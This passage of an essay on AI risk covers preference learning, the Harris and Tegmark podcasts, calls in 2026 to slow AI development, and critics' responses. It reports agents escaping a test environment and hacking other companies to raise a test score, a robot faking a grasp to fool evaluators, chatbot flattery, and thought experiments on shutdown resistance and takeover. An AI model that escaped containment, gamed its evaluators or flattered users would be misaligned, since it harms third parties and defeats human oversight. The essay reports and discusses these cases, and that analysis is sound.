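AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, received a grant of $49,310. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) said the money would pay for another year of work, including a part-time researcher. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers did not rule out an early arrival. The combined forecast of the 352 who answered gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

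The institute's January 2017 conference at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975, had a less concrete result. Attendees adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those who voted. One was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Another was that systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The principles were not enforceable and did not specify those measures. They made it more respectable for AI researchers to discuss superintelligence, though that effect is hard to measure.

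The June 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is the best evidence against the objection that early safety research would be wasted. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognize but can't easily specify, as with the ride to the airport. A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the system then practiced to earn a high score from it.

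The reward model gives each clip a total score R. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They also spent about two hours writing a formula for the backflip by hand, which worked, but the result was less elegant.

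OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips, and used it to train ChatGPT. So research on simulated robots and Atari games transferred to a very different kind of machine that the researchers had not yet seen. A problem from the experiments transferred too. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A system trained on human approval learns to earn approval, which is one reason chatbots flatter their users.

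This success shows that people could do useful work before the dangerous systems existed. It doesn't show that the average project was worth the money, since it is easy in hindsight to pick the paper that everyone went on to use. The method also made chatbots much more pleasant to use, so companies had commercial reasons to develop it, and someone might have done so without any interest in superintelligence. It doesn't solve the problem Harris and Tegmark cared about most, because people can't reliably compare answers they don't understand.

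### The calls to slow down in 2026

The early dates now look much more plausible than Ng's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in July 2026 that the leading labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

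Two of the four safety tasks in Grimmett's notes, containment and security against hacking, have also become practical problems. Both failed in an incident that OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026. Its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

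Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI paused its model training afterward, so in a sense people did learn from a mistake. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage, and that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right, trial and error will not work for much longer.

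The lead-time rule shows why the debate has moved from starting safety research to slowing AI down. If the research takes 30 years, as Tegmark thought it might, work that began with the 2015 grants will finish in 2045. Since the start date is now fixed, people can only speed up the research, perhaps by having AI do it, or delay superintelligence.

Neither man had proposed a delay at the time. Tegmark said on Science Friday that stopping technology was impossible and that people shouldn't try. Harris told his TED audience that the train had left the station and there was "no brake to pull". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop a way to slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that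 the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Tegmark's reasoning for starting safety work early applies here too, since these tools also take time to build.

Amodei signed the letter, but he thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when Tegmark's institute called for a pause. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, are a gold mine of insight. His version of the wasted-research objection is better than Ng's because he explains when research becomes productive. But it is in slight tension with his own work. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, which got useful results from systems far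 simpler than the models of 2023. The two positions are compatible if early research is worthwhile but an early slowdown is not, since a slowdown sacrifices much more than research does and achieves less when there is little to study.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The Asilomar principles had called for strict control of self-improving systems but did not specify how to achieve it. The proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic has adopted a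 14-day wait for itself and delayed a stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with this. After the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race between companies was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the proposals are far too weak. He had compared Amodei's first plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

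Amodei's own estimate supports part of that complaint. He wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. At 14 days per model, Anthropic would need 26 frontier models to gain one year, even if each wait delayed progress by its full length. With the longer wait he wants in law, it would need four to six models.

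## How the conversation entered popular debate about AI risk

Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning the public about AI for about three years when the episode came out. The podcast gave listeners well over an hour of argument, more than headlines about famous men's fears could offer, and reached people who had not gone looking for the subject. The feed of Making Sense (2017) shows that Harris's previous episode, eight days earlier, was about identity politics, white nationalism and the events in Charlottesville.

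Many people could have heard the conversation, and Harris reused parts of it for years. Nobody seems to have measured whether it changed anyone's mind.

### The book launch

The episode was part of the publicity for *Life 3.0*. The Verge and Tegmark's institute published interviews with him on the same day, and he appeared on the public radio program Science Friday soon afterward. These interviews covered many of the same topics, so someone who started worrying about superintelligence that September could have got the idea from any of them, or from the book.

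The Future of Life Institute advertises its interview with praise for the book from Musk, Hawking and Ray Kurzweil. Musk had paid for most of the institute's safety grants and Hawking was one of its advisers, so their support is no surprise. Kurzweil's is more surprising, because Tegmark had counted him among the digital utopians who weren't worried. Barack Obama later put the book on his list of favorites for 2018, which is evidence of the book's reach but not the podcast's.

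Tegmark also took the argument to other podcasts. He was the very first guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast and returned for episode 155.

Grimmett's *Notes* is the best record of how a listener responded to episode 94. It begins with the benefits of superintelligence, which he thought people neglect, such as help with medicine and justice. It ends with Tegmark's career advice to his children, which is to choose fields that computers are bad at or where customers will pay extra for a human. Grimmett took more from the episode than a fear of extinction, but he doesn't say whether it changed his mind about anything.

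### Harris's other guests

Harris had interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI in 2016, and he spoke with Kevin Kelly, who rejects the idea of a superhuman AI, in 2017. He interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on alignment, in February 2018, and Nick Bostrom in March 2019. A month later, he released an episode of nearly four hours with Russell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the historian George Dyson about *Possible Minds* (2019), Edge's anthology of 25 ways of looking at AI. Regular listeners therefore heard the case for worrying about AI many times, as well as some of its critics.

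Tegmark's biggest contribution to this series may have come before either of his own AI conversations with Harris, when he helped organize a conference in Puerto Rico. In the transcript MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, Harris recalls first meeting Yudkowsky there. Harris, by his own account a novice, began to take the subject seriously at that conference.

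The Yudkowsky episode, which came five months after Tegmark's, shows how hard it is to trace an idea to one conversation. Harris defined intelligence as the ability to meet goals, perhaps in many different environments. This is close to Tegmark's definition, but Yudkowsky remarked that it also matched some AI textbooks. Harris then argued that AI will never be merely "human-level", because even his phone's calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Grimmett had noted a similar argument in episode 94, but Harris said the idea of human-level AI had always struck him as a mirage, so he may not have learned the argument from Tegmark.

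Yudkowsky quoted Tegmark by name, repeating his remark that the real story of AlphaZero was its victory over the programmers of earlier Go and chess software. But DeepMind announced AlphaZero's chess results in December 2017, more than three months after episode 94, so Yudkowsky must have picked up the remark elsewhere.

The two guests also had different failures in mind, though popular accounts often conflate them. In Tegmark's example, a self-driving car does what its passenger literally asked. Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, and he complained to Harris that people had distorted it in retelling it. In the popular version, somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and it follows its orders too well.

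Yudkowsky said that nobody at Google would be dumb enough to give an AI that order. He worried that researchers would fail to give the machine the goal they intended, and that it would pursue something more or less random. Its main goal might turn out to be making tiny molecular shapes that happened to look like paperclips. More careful instructions would help with Tegmark's car, but not with a machine that never adopted them as its goal. In the terms of *Life 3.0*, the car has failed to learn what its passenger wants, while Yudkowsky's machine has failed to adopt or keep the goal its makers intended.

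Some of the examples have lasted well. Yudkowsky quoted Russell's line that a robot can't bring the coffee if it's dead, which makes the same point as Tegmark's example of a robot with a dinner to cook. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used nearly the same words on Making Sense in 2025. Tegmark's example of an anthill in the path of a dam spread even faster. Hawking used it in a Reddit Q&A in October 2015, about two weeks after Harris released his first conversation with Tegmark. Hawking and Tegmark knew each other through the institute, so either may have got it from the other. The podcast was one of several places where a small group of people tried out the same examples.

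### The documentary

Harris published an edited version of the conversation as a chapter of his 2020 book *Making Sense*. He reused it in audio on 22 November 2022, when he released "Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence", part of a documentary series by the filmmaker Jay Shapiro. Shapiro thought that many old episodes were still worth hearing but that listeners had lost track of them, according to Summify's *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-written summary. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later, so the old arguments had just been republished when many people became curious about AI.

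Unlike episode 94, the documentary puts Tegmark in the same program as people who disagree with him. The description from Making Sense (2022) gives the order. Yudkowsky opens with the difficulty of controlling a machine and giving it the right values. Shapiro then introduces Bostrom's four kinds of advanced AI:

- an oracle, which answers questions
- a genie, which carries out a command
- a sovereign, which acts on a broad mandate
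- a tool, which does a specific task

Tegmark then explains how careful people need to be. Russell returns to the problem of values, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt talks about terrorism and weapons, and the psychologist Paul Bloom discusses life with humanlike machines. Gopnik questions whether deep learning is leading toward superintelligence. David Deutsch speaks last and argues that many fears about alignment come from a misunderstanding of how knowledge grows.

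That order gives the critics an advantage, since a listener who stays to the end hears Deutsch's objection after all the warnings. But the program isn't a debate, because Shapiro took the clips from separate conversations and Tegmark never gets to answer Deutsch.

The description doesn't say which of Tegmark's appearances the clips come from. The candidates are episode 18, episode 94, and the 2018 conversation with Rebecca Goldstein. The summary contains two clues, a mention of the prison run by five-year-olds and a contrast between learning from mistakes and the kind of safety engineering used for the Apollo missions.

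The prison story probably comes from episode 94, because it is in *Life 3.0* and containment came up in that episode but not in episode 18. If so, Harris's listeners heard it in 2017, although Grimmett left it out. The main doubt is that the summary doesn't name the speaker, so Shapiro may be retelling the story himself. The Apollo passage also fits episode 94, but the evidence is weaker because Tegmark made the case for safety engineering almost everywhere he went.

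### Tegmark's campaigns

In 2017 Tegmark said he wasn't telling readers whether to worry, and he thought it was impossible to stop technology. But he was already an activist, having started the institute three years before the book. According to the title of his 2022 interview with Wiblin and Harris, a "put-up-or-shut-up" resolution got him to work on AI.

In March 2023 the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk, Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The labs did not stop, but the letter got newspapers and politicians talking about a pause, which Tegmark's book had not done.

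In October 2025, the institute asked for much more than a six-month pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The ban would have no fixed end date and could be permanent if the conditions were never met. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

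The second condition gives the public a direct say. Tegmark had told Conn that people like him should not decide alone what goals a superintelligence should have, and the statement applies the same principle to whether to build one.

Tegmark has also continued to discuss AI as a parent. At a symposium called "Raised by AI", recorded for Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, he said he had spent the morning playing with his three-year-old son and did not want AI to raise him. In 2017, his advice for his children was about finding work that machines couldn't do well.

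### Harris and Andreessen

The 2023 letter made AI risk a political argument, and opponents soon replied. That June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He wrote that living things evolved to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Harris debated the essay with him on the podcast later that month.

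Harris's case doesn't depend on a machine coming alive. He had told Yudkowsky in 2018 that machines will have no natural goals except those people give them, so he and Andreessen agree that AI hasn't inherited an animal's drives. But Harris draws the opposite conclusion from Andreessen, because a machine without natural goals also has no common sense about which side effects people would hate. His example was an AI told to cure Alzheimer's disease. Turning it off would stop it from finding the cure, so its designers have to make sure it will let them turn it off.

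Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is poor because toasters aren't asked to make plans. He raised a better objection in the same 2023 essay when he asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI were offering and what would prove them wrong. That was a fair question to put to Harris at the time, since he relied mostly on thought experiments. Developers have since answered part of it by testing AI systems for deception and unauthorized action, but they can't test the claim about a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

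### Harris's recent views

Harris did not always put AI first. In June 2020 he was a guest on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most*. He said the most basic problem was getting people to agree on facts, which he called "value alignment, not with superintelligent AI, but with other human beings". He worried about an accidental nuclear war and thought a ruined civilization was much more likely than extinction. AI took up about 12 minutes of the 90-minute conversation.

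He was also pessimistic about persuasion, though persuading people has been his main contribution. He called conversation the only tool people have. But after watching Americans argue over the basic facts of Covid-19, he said that if the public could not be convinced that such threats deserved attention, competent people in power would have to deal with them in private.

In his TED talk, Harris had argued that even 50 years might be too little time to prepare. By 2025 he sounded more urgent. He devoted an episode of his podcast to Yudkowsky and Soares that year, and in October he previewed an eight-part documentary series by the journalists Andy Mills and Gregory Warner, in which both he and Tegmark appear. In Making Sense's *The Last Invention* (2025), he tells Mills and Warner that humanity has a "tightrope walk" to perform in this generation, "Not a hundred years from now".

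In his introduction to the same episode, Harris recommends the series over his own work for explaining the issue to friends and family. He says it represents both sides in a way that he doesn't, because he is "so in touch with one side of it". He adds that people who aren't in touch with that side now strike him as "fairly crazy and doctrinaire". These remarks are a useful warning that his own interviews may be one-sided.

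On 30 December 2025, he told listeners to Making Sense that the people building and funding AI were "telling us we're in coin-toss land". He also doubted that American politics could cope with the economic disruption, even if the technology worked perfectly.

Sam Harris's 2026 episodes cover more than extinction. In April he and the technology ethicist Tristan Harris (no relation) discussed the race between AI labs, possible US-China cooperation, and AI's effect on ordinary people's political power (Making Sense, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, 2026). They also drew a parallel with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that made nuclear war vivid to Americans. In June Sam Harris and Richard Dawkins talked about whether language models might be conscious (Making Sense, *Sam Harris Receives the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award*, 2026). Harris returned to that question in July with Bloom, and they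 also discussed AI companions for lonely people (Making Sense, *Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). Consciousness had already been a listed topic for episode 94 in 2017.

### What the episode may have changed

The audience figures are large but cover the whole show. By May 2020 the podcast had more than 100 million downloads, according to Harris, and his YouTube channel has 849,000 subscribers, according to Summify's *Sam Harris*. About 200 episodes were out by 2020, so the average was roughly half a million downloads per episode. This is only a rough guide to the audience for episode 94, because popular guests may have drawn far more downloads than others and some people may have downloaded episodes without listening to them.

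There is better evidence for the influence of some of Harris's other episodes. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on the threat of automation, says in a blurb for Harris's book that the podcast "essentially launched" his campaign. Blurbs tend to exaggerate, but Yang was describing events he knew firsthand.

The podcast's influence is clearer in the case of Harris's episodes with the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found Giving What We Can. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to the EA Forum's entry on Harris, the episodes led so many people to take the pledge, including Harris himself, that they have been described as the most successful effective altruism podcast episodes ever.

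Each pledge records a name and a date, so the organization can see who joins after an episode and ask them why. Tegmark's listeners had nothing similar to sign. Some may have switched careers or donated to his institute because of the episode, but no source connects them to it. This makes any effect much harder to find, but doesn't show that it was smaller.

Critics worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Andrew Ng had complained that it distracted from lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects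 on society or its possible benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, that the public has a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't settle Ng's version, which was about how policymakers spend their limited time and money. The experiments also tested headlines, and a long conversation with a sympathetic host might have a larger or more lasting effect.
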